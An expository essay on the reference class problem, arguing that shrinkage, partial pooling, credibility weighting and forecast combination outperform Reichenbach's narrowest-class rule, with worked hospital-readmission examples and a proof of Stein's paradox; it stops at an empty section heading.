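# Shrinkage and partial pooling as alternatives to the narrowest reference class

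## The narrowest-class rule and its difficulty

The reference class problem is how to choose which group's statistics should guide a prediction about a single case, given that every case belongs to many groups. Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a patient will be readmitted as an emergency within a month of an operation. The hospital has records of 10,000 people who had that operation there, of whom 10% were readmitted as emergencies within a month. Ten of those people were the patient's age and had the same rare blood disorder, and two of the ten were readmitted, a rate of 20%. The 10% figure is a precise estimate for the broad class, but nearly everyone in that class lacked the disorder. The people in the narrow class were much more like the patient, but the 20% figure is based on only ten records.

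Philosophers have traditionally answered by choosing one of the two classes, and they usually advise taking the narrowest one with usable data. Statisticians have alternative methods, called shrinkage and partial pooling, that use the rates from both classes to predict a value in between.

### Reference classes and direct inference

The term "reference class" comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who treated every probability as a relation between two classes in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*. For a die, the throws form the reference class and the throws that land on six form the attribute class. The probability of a six is the frequency of sixes among the throws as the throws continue. A reference class is a group that a case belongs to and whose observed frequency or average is used to predict that case. On Reichenbach's view, "the probability that this patient will return"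 is incomplete until someone names the reference class.

Direct inference is the step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one member. Insurers, weather forecasters and doctors make such inferences all the time. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn gives the example that 5% of dogs have fleas, so the probability that Flint, the neighbour's dog, has fleas is 0.05. But Flint is also a small-breed dog, a dachshund and a brown dog, and the frequency of fleas may differ in each of these classes.

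Reichenbach thought that, strictly speaking, a single event has no probability. He defended applying a class's probability to a single case on practical grounds, since somebody who bets against a six on every throw of a die will win about five bets in six. Because this defence rests on results over many predictions, it seems fair to judge his advice about choosing classes by such results too. Such results don't settle whether an individual patient has one true probability. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, separate the two issues and call the obstacle to estimating one person's probability the *individual* reference class problem.

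When nobody has specified a class, Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest reference class for which we have reliable statistics". He had in mind a physician asked for the chance that a certain person will die. *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* (Fetzer 1977) quotes a fuller version from Reichenbach's textbook. If a man is 21 and has tuberculosis, the physician should look at 21-year-olds with tuberculosis, the class common to both descriptions. The physician may disregard classes that make no difference, such as people with the same initials.

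### Why specificity appeals, and where it runs out

The argument for using the narrowest class is that a forecaster should not discard relevant information. A physician who knows that a 21-year-old man has tuberculosis, but quotes the death rate for all 21-year-olds, leaves out the fact that matters most to the man's risk of death.

Simple arithmetic supports the intuition. Suppose a broad class with a 10% event rate consists of two equal halves, one with a true rate of 5% and the other with 15%. A forecaster who predicts 10% for everybody is always five percentage points away from the true rate of the person's half. A forecaster who knows and uses the two rates matches it exactly. If both halves had the same rate, dividing the class would leave the predictions unchanged. So for a forecaster who knows the frequencies exactly, dividing a class further can improve the predictions on average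 and cannot make them worse. Buchholz (2023) notes in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* that philosophers have proved more general versions of this result.

The narrowest-class rule depends on knowing the frequencies exactly. Nothing naturally stops the narrowing before the class has only one member, and its frequency is then either 0 or 1. Thorn points out that a flat preference for narrower classes would therefore defeat every interesting direct inference, because the narrowest class containing an individual such as Flint contains only that individual. Fetzer makes a similar point with a 1970 Audi that would not start one misty morning in Kentucky. Once the description includes the mileage, the garage, the hour and the cup of coffee half an hour before, no other event in history fits it.

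A court has tried something close to this. In December 1991, officers at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York arrested Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin, and the evidence showed at least seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total amount he carried on all eight trips. As Buchholz recounts, the first calculation multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, which amounts to predicting seven trips from a class of one. That judgment did not stand because it lacked "specific evidence". The next estimate used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips. This broader class also has a spread of amounts to examine.

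### The proviso as a threshold

In Reichenbach's rule, the word "reliable" has to keep the reference class from narrowing to a single case. Buchholz observes that Reichenbach did not specify the term further, and that the philosopher Alan Hájek considers the notion itself vague. Anyone who applies the rule therefore has to decide what counts as reliable.

For data years 1989 to 2022, the US National Center for Health Statistics drew such a line at 20 deaths, printing an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, describe this limit as convenient, "if somewhat arbitrary". Their formula for the relative standard error, the typical random error as a percentage of the rate, is 100 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. This gives 22.9% at 19 deaths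 and 22.4% at 20, so a rate based on 20 deaths was printed and one based on 19 was not, although the two were almost equally reliable.

Starting with the 2023 data, the center judges a rate's precision by the width of its confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. According to its notes, *Underlying Cause of Death*, the public database of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, withholds a rate if its 95% interval is wider than 160% of the rate. For a simple death rate, this cut-off falls between seven and eight deaths, though the agency separately hides counts below ten for confidentiality. A class with twelve deaths, which failed the old cut-off, passes the new one. These rules are for publishing rates, but a follower of Reichenbach needs a similar cut-off for prediction.

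Suppose the hospital in the example sets such a cutoff at ten records, and the narrow class has nine records and two events. The class is too small, so the hospital ignores it and predicts 10%. Then a tenth patient with the blood disorder has the operation and recovers without coming back. The rate in the narrow class falls from 22% to 20%, but the class now qualifies, so the prediction for the next such patient doubles to 20%. A good outcome in a very similar patient has raised the predicted risk, because the hospital has gone from ignoring the narrow class to ignoring the other 9,990 records.

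Moving the line does not help much. A low one lets in rates that are mostly luck. With a line at 1,000 records the narrow rate will be fairly trustworthy when it takes over, but until then the hospital ignores as many as 999 records of closely similar patients, and the whole attraction of specificity was that it kept relevant information in use. Reichenbach seems to have felt some of this. In a phrase that Fetzer quotes, the task is one of "balancing the importance of the prediction against the reliability available". Yet whatever balance the forecaster strikes, what comes out is a single class, taken whole. (Henry Kyburg and others later proposed more refined rules for such conflicts.)

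### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Comparing the two classes requires a measure of how wrong the estimate from each is likely to be. An *estimator* is a method for turning data into a number, such as "divide the events by the records". Here it estimates the true event rate in the narrow class, $\theta$, which is the frequency that would emerge if the hospital could treat an enormous number of patients with the disorder. A bad estimator can come close to $\theta$ by luck on one set of data, so statisticians imagine drawing the data afresh many times and applying the estimator each time.

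The *bias* is the gap between the average of those results and the true value. The *sampling variance* is the average squared distance of the results from their own average, so it measures how much they vary from one draw to the next. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance of the results from the true value.

It can make sense to speak of fresh draws even though the hospital has a record for every patient it ever treated. Kochanek and colleagues face the same issue with death registers, which are complete counts, and they regard the deaths that occurred as one of a large series of possible results under the same circumstances. In their worked examples, a cancer death rate of 186.0 per 100,000, based on 565,469 deaths, has a 95% interval from 185.5 to 186.5. A rate of 39.5 for American Indian and Alaska Native girls aged one to four, based on 50 deaths, has an interval from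 29.3 to 52.1.

A simple identity connects the three quantities. Write $\hat\theta$ for the estimate and $m$ for its average over repeated draws. The error $\hat\theta - \theta$ is the sum of $\hat\theta - m$ and $m - \theta$. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because $\hat\theta - m$ does. What remains is

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2.$$

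Suppose the true rate in the narrow class is 20%. The narrow estimate then has no bias. Its variance is $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, which for ten records is $0.2 \times 0.8 / 10 = 0.016$, or 160 in squared percentage points, so a typical error is nearly 13 points. The broad estimate has almost no variance (0.09 on the same scale), but it centres on 10%, and this bias of 10 points adds 100 when squared. The expected squared error is therefore 160 for the narrow estimate and about 100 for the broad one. On average, the hospital would do better to ignore the disorder than to rely on ten records of it, even though patients with the disorder return twice as often as others.

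This is less perverse than it can look, because the hospital has no way of knowing that the narrow class's 2 in 10 is exactly right in the example. Ten records from a class with a true rate of 10% would show two or more events about 26% of the time, and ten from a class with a true rate of 40% would show two or fewer about 17% of the time.

The broad class does not always give the better estimate. Ghosh, in *Small Area Estimation*, makes the same comparison for incomes in small areas: the overall average has a lower mean squared error than an area's own figure if its bias for that area is not too large. In the hospital example, the broad rate is the better estimate as long as the true narrow rate is between about 4% and 23%.

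Narrowing a class usually lowers the bias and raises the variance. The variance rises because the estimate rests on fewer records. The bias usually falls because the remaining cases are more alike, but a single step can raise it. If smokers have a higher rate than the population, but smokers who exercise have the same rate as the population, then narrowing the class from everybody to smokers moves the estimate for an exercising smoker further from the truth. Buchholz connects this trade-off with underfitting, where a model has too few variables and misses real differences, and overfitting, where a model has too many, fits chance patterns in its sample and predicts new cases badly.

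### A third option

Buchholz describes one response from the legal scholar Edward Cheng, who proposes treating each candidate class as a statistical model and picking the one with the best score on the Akaike information criterion. The criterion rewards fit to the data and penalises extra variables. This method is better reasoned than a fixed count of records, but it still uses one class and sets the others aside.

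But nothing forces a choice. The hospital could blend the two rates and predict some value between 10% and 20%. Take the halfway point, simply because it is easy to calculate. The bias is then half that of the broad estimate, so the squared bias falls to a quarter. Only half of the narrow estimate's random error gets through, so its variance falls to a quarter as well. With a true narrow rate of 20% the mean squared error is $25 + 40 = 65$, against 100 for the broad class and 160 for the narrow one. The same calculation for other true rates gives these mean squared errors, in squared percentage points:

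| True rate in the narrow class | Narrow class only | Broad class only | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 0 | 23 |
| 15% | 128 | 25 | 38 |
| 20% | 160 | 100 | 65 |
| 25% | 188 | 225 | 103 |
| 30% | 210 | 400 | 153 |
| 40% | 240 | 900 | 285 |

The broad class does best for true rates from 10% to about 17%, the halfway estimate from there to about 36%, and the narrow class above that. The halfway estimate does not come last in any row, which is somewhat reassuring for a hospital that does not know which row applies to it.

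Blending also removes the jump. When the tenth patient recovers uneventfully, the halfway prediction falls from 16% to 15%, a small change in the direction the evidence supports. The only reason to split the weight equally is convenience. A narrow class with two records should get less weight than one with two thousand, so the weights should depend on how reliable each rate is.

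## How reliability sets the weights

To weight its two rates by reliability, the hospital needs a measure of the likely error in each. The main possible source of error is chance for the 20% rate, the *specific estimate*, and any real difference between patients with the blood disorder and the rest for the 10% rate, the *general estimate*.

The sampling variance, $\sigma^2$, measures how reliable the specific estimate is. For a class with a true rate of 10%, it is about $0.09/n$ for $n$ records, since $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. With ten records, $\sigma^2$ is 0.009, so the typical error is 9.5 percentage points.

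The reliability of the general estimate depends on the *between-group variance*, $\tau^2$. The hospital's records contain many other classes as narrow as this one, such as patients of a certain age with diabetes or with one kidney. Each has its own true readmission rate, and $\tau^2$ measures how much those rates differ. Suppose they typically lie five percentage points from the overall 10%, so that $\tau = 0.05$ and $\tau^2 = 0.0025$. This value is an assumption, but statisticians usually estimate $\tau$ from many classes together because it cannot be estimated from one.

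### The normal model

Let $x$ be the specific estimate, $\mu$ the general estimate and $\theta$ the true rate in the narrow class. The simplest model uses two normal distributions, or bell curves. Before looking at the ten records, the hospital expects $\theta$ to be near $\mu$, with variance $\tau^2$. This is the *prior distribution*. For any given $\theta$, the observed rate $x$ will be near $\theta$, with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' theorem, the plausibility of each possible $\theta$ after the hospital has seen $x$ is proportional to the product of the two curves:

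$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)\times\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Expanding the squares and dropping the factors that do not contain $\theta$ leaves

$$\exp\left(-\frac12\left(\frac1{\tau^2}+\frac1{\sigma^2}\right)\theta^2+\left(\frac{\mu}{\tau^2}+\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)\theta\right).$$

The tutorial on this model in fiveMinuteStats, an online collection of short statistics lessons, uses a shortcut from here. Any curve of the form $\exp(-\frac12 P\theta^2 + Q\theta)$ is a normal curve with mean $Q/P$. The mean of the updated distribution, called the *posterior mean*, is therefore

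$$\frac{\mu/\tau^2 + x/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2+1/\sigma^2} = w\,x+(1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The middle step multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $\tau^2\sigma^2$. The *specific weight* $w$ is the specific estimate's share of the blend. *Posterior mean* (Cook, 2026) describes the left-hand form as an average weighted by precision, where precision is 1 divided by the variance.

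For two readmissions in ten, $w = 0.0025/(0.0025+0.009)$, or about 0.22, and the estimate is $0.22 \times 20\% + 0.78 \times 10\%$, or 12.2%. If the narrow class had shown the same 20% rate in 1,000 records, $\sigma^2$ would be 0.00009, $w$ would be about 0.97 and the estimate 19.7%. The weight changes gradually in between:

| Events and records | Typical sampling error (points) | Specific weight | Estimate |
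|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 13.4 | 0.12 | 11.2% |
| 2 in 10 | 9.5 | 0.22 | 12.2% |
| 8 in 40 | 4.7 | 0.53 | 15.3% |
| 20 in 100 | 3.0 | 0.74 | 17.4% |
| 200 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 19.7% |

*Empirical Bayes for multiple sample sizes* (Said, 2017) explains the formula in terms of variance. Observed group averages differ both because the groups really differ and because each average comes from a sample. The variances from these two sources, $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$, add up to the total variance among observed averages. The specific weight is the share of that total that reflects real differences. Among classes of ten records at this hospital, that share is only about 22%, so the hospital should treat about 22% of the gap between 20% and 10% as real.

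The estimate depends on $\tau$ as well as on the number of records. If narrow classes typically differed from the overall rate by two points instead of five, the estimate for two in ten would be 10.4%. If they differed by ten points, it would be 15.3%.

If the hospital calculated $\sigma^2$ from the narrow class's own rate, a class with no readmissions in ten would have an apparent variance of zero, and the hospital would treat 0% as the exact truth. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) describes a milder version of this problem in physics. Suppose two detectors count the same kind of event and record 80 and 120. The plain average is 100, but a physicist who takes each count as its own variance gets 96, because the lower count looks more precise and gets more weight. This weighting biases the result downward when the counts differ only by chance.

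### Choosing one class as a limiting case

When $w = 1$, the hospital uses the specific estimate alone, as the narrowest-class rule recommends. The weight approaches 1 when the sampling variance is tiny, or when true rates differ so much between classes that the overall rate is no guide. When $w = 0$, the hospital merges the narrow class into the broad one, which is right if $\tau$ is zero and the disorder makes no difference. A rule with a cut-off at ten records switches from $w = 0$ to $w = 1$ at the tenth record, whereas in the normal model that record raises $w$ from 0.20 to 0.22.

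The same weight also minimises the mean squared error, and showing this does not require bell curves. The error of the blend is

$$w\,x+(1-w)\,\mu-\theta = w\,(x-\theta)+(1-w)\,(\mu-\theta).$$

The luck in ten records is unrelated to how unusual the class is, so the cross term disappears when we square the error and average over many narrow classes. The mean squared error is $w^2\sigma^2+(1-w)^2\tau^2$. Its slope with respect to $w$ is $2w\sigma^2 - 2(1-w)\tau^2$, which is zero at $w=\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$.

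For classes of ten records, $\sigma^2$ is 90 and $\tau^2$ is 25, in squared percentage points. These are the average squared errors of the specific and general estimates when each is used alone. The halfway blend has an average squared error of 29, and the best blend has 20. The gain over the general estimate is modest because ten records add little. The gain is larger at 36 records, where the two estimates are equally reliable. Each then has an average squared error of 25, and the best blend has 12.5. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* includes the same result, that the blend removes half the expected error when the variances are equal.

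These figures are averages over many classes, and the blend can perform badly for an exceptional one. If the true rate for patients with the disorder were 40%, the 0.22 weight would give a mean squared error of 563, compared with 240 for the narrow rate alone. That true rate would be six times the typical distance from the overall rate, so finding such a class would suggest that $\tau$ was too small or that the class did not belong with the others.

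Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, works out the best weight for a single case by replacing $\tau^2$ in the formula with the squared gap between the general estimate and the truth. For a true rate of 20%, the gap is 10 points and the sampling variance is 160, so the best weight is $100/260$, or 0.38, and the mean squared error is 62. Rasmusen calls this an "oracle" estimator, because anyone who could calculate the weight would already know the answer. Because the squared gap is unknown in practice, the usual formula uses its average over similar classes, $\tau^2$.

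### Imaginary earlier patients

A normal distribution with mean 10% and standard deviation 5% puts about 2% of its probability on negative readmission rates, which make no sense. For counts, statisticians often use a *beta distribution* instead, which covers only values from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. After $s$ events in $n$ records, the posterior mean is

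$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}=\frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{s}{n}+\frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

This is the *beta-binomial* model. The right-hand side is again a blend of the specific and general rates, with $w=n/(a+b+n)$. The prior has the same effect as $a+b$ imaginary earlier cases, of which $a$ had the event. Cook calls $a+b$ the prior's effective sample size.

To match the hospital's assumptions, the beta distribution needs a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0025. Its variance is $0.09/(a+b+1)$, so $a+b$ must be 35, with $a = 3.5$. The hospital in effect starts every narrow class with 35 imaginary patients, 3.5 of whom came back. Two readmissions in ten give $(3.5+2)/(35+10)$, or 12.2%, and 200 in 1,000 give 19.7%, the same as before. (The normal model amounts to 36 imaginary patients. The small difference arises because $0.09/n$ is the sampling variance for a class at exactly 10%, while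 the average over all the classes is $0.0875/n$.)

Under the cut-off rule, a tenth patient's good recovery doubled the predicted risk from 10% to 20%. The beta-binomial model predicts a 12.5% risk after two readmissions among nine patients, and the tenth patient's recovery lowers that to 12.2%.

An inaccurate prior matters less as records accumulate. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a textbook chapter, gives an example using the Bechdel test, which a film passes if two women in it talk to each other about something besides a man. Two analysts start with the same prior, equivalent to having seen 15 films, 14 of which passed. One then finds 6 passes among 13 films and the other finds 46 among 99, so both observe a rate of about 46%. The first analyst's estimate is 71%, because the prior still has more than half the weight, while the second analyst's is 53%.

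### Credibility in insurance

Insurers have faced the hospital's problem for more than a century. In *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), Whitney considered how to price workers' compensation insurance for a single machine shop. The shop has its own accident record and belongs to a class with an average accident rate. The insurer should rely mainly on the class if the shop is small, but the shop's own record may be the better guide if it is large.

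Whitney saw that the weight should depend on more than size. If all machine shops were equally dangerous, any difference in their records would be chance, and the insurer should ignore it. The more the shops truly differ, the more an unusual record means. A colleague, W. W. Greene, proposed full merging, which assumes that the shops do not differ and weights each record only by its amount of experience. Whitney also gave less weight to class rates based on little data. In the hospital example, the sampling variance of the general estimate is added to $\tau^2$, but with 10,000 records the addition is negligible.

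Whitney gave the shop's own record a weight of $Pn/(Pn+K)$, where $P$ is the class's accident rate and $n$ is the number of workers, so $Pn$ is the expected number of accidents. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $P$ gives $n/(n+k)$, where $k = K/P$. Actuaries call this the *credibility factor*. With the hospital's numbers, $k$ is 36. Whitney thought insurers would have to set $K$ by judgement. He noted that the plan needed no neutral zones or maximum adjustments, because the formula already limited the changes. The only remaining cut-off excluded firms too small to be worth the cost of rating.

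The modern theory owes much to the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann. Bühlmann (1966), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, dismissed the idea that a fair premium makes everybody pay their own claims, which would be the narrowest-class rule applied to insurance. The insurer has to estimate each customer's expected claims, and the customer's record helps only when combined with knowledge of how customers across the portfolio differ. Bühlmann proposed using the linear formula that comes closest, in squared error, to the full Bayesian answer.

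The online textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* presents the result as $Z=n/(n+K)$, where $K$ is the average variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the true averages. Dividing the top and bottom by $n$ and multiplying both by $\tau^2$ gives $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. For the hospital, $K$ is $0.0875/0.0025 = 35$, which is the number of imaginary patients in the beta-binomial model.

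The Society of Actuaries also teaches an older method, limited fluctuation credibility. It weights the customer's own figure by how much random variation the insurer will tolerate in it. This keeps premiums steady but ignores how much customers really differ, so a long record can get the same weight in a uniform class as in a varied one. Bühlmann's method accounts for those differences, so it seems better suited to prediction.

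### When the two errors are related

The weights so far assume that the errors of the two estimates are unrelated, but often they are related. If the hospital's records miss patients who went to a different hospital when they fell ill again, both of its rates will be too low. Two economists who study the same figures may both fail to predict the same recession.

Let $A$ be the mean squared error of the specific estimate and $B$ that of the general estimate. Let $C$ be the average product of their errors, which is positive if they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The blend with specific weight $w$ then has a mean squared error of

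$$w^2A+(1-w)^2B+2w(1-w)C.$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $w(A+B-2C)=B-C$, and so

$$w=\frac{B-C}{A+B-2C}.$$

This is a minimum because $A+B-2C$ is the average squared difference between the two estimates, which is positive unless they always agree. The formula reduces to the normal-model weight when $A=\sigma^2$, $B=\tau^2$ and $C=0$. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Bates and Granger proposed these weights in 1969 for pairs of economic forecasts. Their version was for unbiased forecasts, but the formula also works for biased ones if $A$, $B$ and $C$ include the biases. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* add that the best combination never has a larger expected error than the better of the two forecasts. This is because using either forecast alone is one of the possible combinations.

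The general estimate's weight is $(A-C)/(A+B-2C)$, so its sign depends on whether $C$ is smaller or larger than $A$. Suppose the specific estimate is 20% with a mean squared error of 4, and the general estimate is 17% with a mean squared error of 9, both in squared percentage points. The best combination for different values of $C$ is:

| $C$ | Specific weight | General weight | Combined estimate | Mean squared error |
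|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 19.2% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 4 |
| 5 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 21% | 3.7 |
| 6 | 3 | −2 | 26% | 0 |

When $C$ is 1, which is less than $A$, each estimate has errors that the other mostly lacks, and blending cancels some of them. Lista explains this by splitting each error into a shared part, with variance $C$, and a separate part. Blending can't remove the shared part, so the weights depend only on the variances of the separate parts, $A-C$ and $B-C$.

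When $C$ equals $A$, the general estimate gets no weight. This happens if somebody produces the general estimate by copying the specific one and adding unrelated mistakes. If those mistakes have a mean square of 5, $B$ is $4+5=9$ and $C$ is 4, as in the table. The general estimate adds only noise to the specific one, so the narrowest-class rule can be exactly right even when the specific estimate is far from perfect.

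When $C$ is 5, above $A$, the general estimate has a negative weight and the combined estimate lies outside the range between the specific and general estimates. This can happen if a rough calculation and a careful one leave out the same thing and the omission affects the rough one more. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain why extrapolating helps. Both estimates are probably wrong in the same direction, the general one by more, and the distance between them indicates how far to correct. In the extreme case where the general error is always exactly twice the specific error, a general estimate of 17% and a specific estimate of 20% mean that the truth is 23%, since the general estimate is six points too low and the specific one three.

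Extrapolating is risky when $C$ is uncertain. In the table, raising $C$ from 5 to 6 moves the combined estimate from 21% to 26%. At 6 the errors are perfectly correlated, and the formula gives an expected error of zero. If the hospital used the weights for 6 when $C$ was really 5, its mean squared error would be 12, three times that of the specific estimate alone. Lista warns physicists about this because assuming perfect correlation can look like the cautious choice. The expected error is largest when $C$ equals $A$ and falls as $C$ rises further.

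Forecasters therefore often forbid negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) relates this practice to shrinkage because, for unbiased forecasts, it has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances and then using the ordinary formula. Weights without this limit have a mixed record. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) addresses the "forecast combination puzzle", in which supposedly optimal weights perform poorly on new data, often worse than a plain average.

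However, a complete ban on negative weights may be too strict. Radchenko and colleagues chose the lower limit on the weights to improve the forecasts, instead of fixing it at zero. When they tested this on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, the best limit was often below zero. In the best cases, the method improved inflation forecasts by more than 10% and unemployment forecasts by more than 20% compared with equal weights.

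## Stein's paradox: why separate averages can be beaten

The best weight in the normal model depends on $\tau^2$, the variance between the groups' true values, and the hospital had to assume a value for it. In 1955 the statistician Charles Stein discovered that a forecaster estimating three or more quantities can gain from shrinkage without any such assumption. Moving all the specific estimates toward a point chosen in advance, by an amount calculated from the data, lowers the expected total error whatever the true values are. This holds even if the quantities are unrelated, which is why statisticians call the result Stein's paradox.

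### The theorem

Suppose a forecaster has $k$ observations, $x_1,\dots,x_k$. Each $x_i$ comes from a normal distribution centred on its own true value $\theta_i$. All the observations have the same known variance $\sigma^2$, and their errors are independent. An observation can be a single measurement or an average over many records. The loss is the total squared error of the $k$ estimates,

$$\sum_{i=1}^k(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2,$$

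and the *risk* of an estimator is its expected loss for a given set of true values. This is the mean squared error from before, summed over the $k$ quantities.

The obvious estimator uses each observation as the estimate of its own true value. Each one contributes $\sigma^2$, so the risk is $k\sigma^2$ for any true values. Efron's *Controversies in the Foundations of Statistics* (1978) recounts that, for a single mean, Gauss proved that no other unbiased linear rule has a lower expected squared error, and that Cramér and Rao extended the proof to all unbiased rules in the 1940s. Any estimator that improves on the obvious one must therefore be biased.

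An estimator is *inadmissible* if some other estimator *dominates* it, meaning that the other's risk is never higher, whatever the true values, and is lower for at least some of them. Admissibility is a weak requirement. *Understanding Stein's paradox* (2021) gives the example of an estimator that ignores the data and always answers 7, which beats a measurement with variance 1 if the truth lies between 6 and 8. The philosophers Vassend, Sober and Fitelson (2017), in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, point out that such constant guesses are admissible, because no other estimator can match their zero error when they are right. Inadmissibility matters more, because a known alternative may be better in every possible situation.

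For one or two quantities, the face-value estimator is admissible. Stein proved that for three or more it is not. In 1961 Stein and a student, Willard James, published an explicit estimator that dominates it:

$$\hat\theta_i=\left(1-\frac{(k-2)\sigma^2}{S}\right)x_i,\qquad S=\sum_{j=1}^k x_j^2.$$

The factor in brackets is the weight given to each specific observation, and the rest of the weight goes to the general value, which here is zero. All $k$ observations get the same weight, which depends on their combined distance from zero, as measured by $S$. For ten observations with variance 1, Efron gives examples in which the weight is 0.33 when $S$ is 12 and 0.99 when $S$ is 800.

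### The proof

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* proves the theorem in a few lines with a fact about normal distributions called Stein's identity. If $x$ is normal with mean $\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $g$ is a smooth function that does not grow too fast, then

$$E[(x-\theta)\,g(x)]=\sigma^2E[g'(x)].$$

To see why, let $f$ be the bell curve of $x$. Its slope is $f'(x)=-(x-\theta)f(x)/\sigma^2$, so $(x-\theta)f(x)=-\sigma^2f'(x)$. The left-hand side of the identity is therefore $-\sigma^2\int g f'\,dx$. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to $g$ and reverses the sign, which leaves $\sigma^2\int g'f\,dx$. The identity is useful because the unknown $\theta$ does not appear inside the average on the right.

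Now write the James–Stein estimate as $x_i-g_i$, where $g_i=(k-2)\sigma^2x_i/S$ is the amount of shrinkage. Its error is $(x_i-\theta_i)-g_i$. Squaring this, adding up over all $k$ quantities and taking the average gives

$$\text{risk}=k\sigma^2-2\sum_iE[(x_i-\theta_i)\,g_i]+E\Big[\sum_ig_i^2\Big].$$

The last term is easy. The squares $x_i^2$ add up to $S$, so $\sum g_i^2=(k-2)^2\sigma^4/S$.

For the middle term, apply Stein's identity to each $x_i$ while holding the others fixed. The slope of $x_i/S$ as $x_i$ changes is $1/S-2x_i^2/S^2$, and these slopes add up to $k/S-2/S=(k-2)/S$. Hence

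$$\sum_iE[(x_i-\theta_i)\,g_i]=(k-2)^2\sigma^4E[1/S].$$

The middle term subtracts this amount twice and the last term adds it back once, so

$$\text{risk}=k\sigma^2-(k-2)^2\sigma^4\,E\!\left[\frac1S\right].$$

Since $S$ is positive, the risk is below $k\sigma^2$ for every set of true values as long as $k$ is at least 3.

Replacing $k-2$ with another constant $c$ changes the saving to $(2c(k-2)-c^2)\sigma^4E[1/S]$. For three or more quantities, the saving is positive for any $c$ between 0 and $2(k-2)$ and largest at $c=k-2$. For two quantities, the expression is $-c^2$ times a positive number, so this kind of shrinkage only makes the estimates worse.

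The saving can be large. Suppose ten quantities all have true value zero. Then $S/\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, so the average of $1/S$ is $1/(8\sigma^2)$. The saving is $64\sigma^2/8 = 8\sigma^2$, and the risk falls from $10\sigma^2$ to $2\sigma^2$. With a hundred quantities, it would fall from $100\sigma^2$ to $2\sigma^2$.

The saving shrinks quickly as the true values move away from the target. For ten quantities that all lie equally far from it, the formula gives:

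| Distance of each true value from the target, in standard errors | Risk, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 80% |
| 1 | 6.21 | 38% |
| 2 | 8.62 | 14% |
| 3 | 9.33 | 7% |
| 5 | 9.75 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 9.94 | 0.6% |

### Why the other observations help

Rasmusen's "oracle" weight for a single case depended on the squared gap between the general estimate and the truth, which nobody knows. Suppose the forecaster applies one weight $w$ to $k$ quantities and shrinks them toward zero. The expected total error is $w^2k\sigma^2+(1-w)^2\sum\theta_i^2$, and the best weight is

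$$w=1-\frac{k\sigma^2}{\sum\theta_i^2+k\sigma^2}.$$

The true values are still unknown, but the denominator is exactly the expected value of $S$, because each $x_i^2$ has an average of $\theta_i^2+\sigma^2$. Putting $S$ in its place gives the James–Stein weight, except that James and Stein have $k-2$ where this has $k$. (A Bayesian argument leads to the same estimator.)

I think this explains most of the paradox. The observations together are evidence about the target's total distance from the true values, even though data on one quantity are no evidence about an unrelated one. A forecaster needs only that total to choose a common weight. A single squared observation is far too erratic to estimate it, but the sum of ten is a fairly good guide.

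The paradox also has a geometric explanation. The $k$ observations form one point in $k$-dimensional space, and the true values form another. One direction in this space runs along the line from the origin to the true point, and the other $k-1$ are perpendicular to it. Error in those perpendicular directions always moves the observed point farther from the origin, just as stepping sideways off a straight road out of town takes a walker farther from town. Efron calculates that with ten observations, each with variance 1, and a true point at a squared distance of 12 from the origin, the observed point is farther out than the true one about 90% of the time.

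*Understanding Stein's paradox* turns this into a rough derivation that it credits to Brown and Zhao. Suppose the error along the line from the origin to the true point is zero, so the observed point is directly to the side of the true one, at a distance $\rho$. The three points then form a right triangle. The forecaster doesn't know the direction of the true point and can only move the estimate along the hypotenuse, toward the origin. The estimate is closest to the true point at the foot of the perpendicular from that point to the hypotenuse, which means shrinking the observation by a fraction $\rho^2/S$. Substituting the most likely value of $\rho$, $\sigma\sqrt{k-2}$, gives the James–Stein formula. But the average of $\rho^2$ is $(k-1)\sigma^2$, which would give a different constant, so the argument explains the form of the estimator better than its exact constant. With one quantity there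 is no sideways error to remove, and with two there is too little to offset the bias in every case.

### Choosing the target

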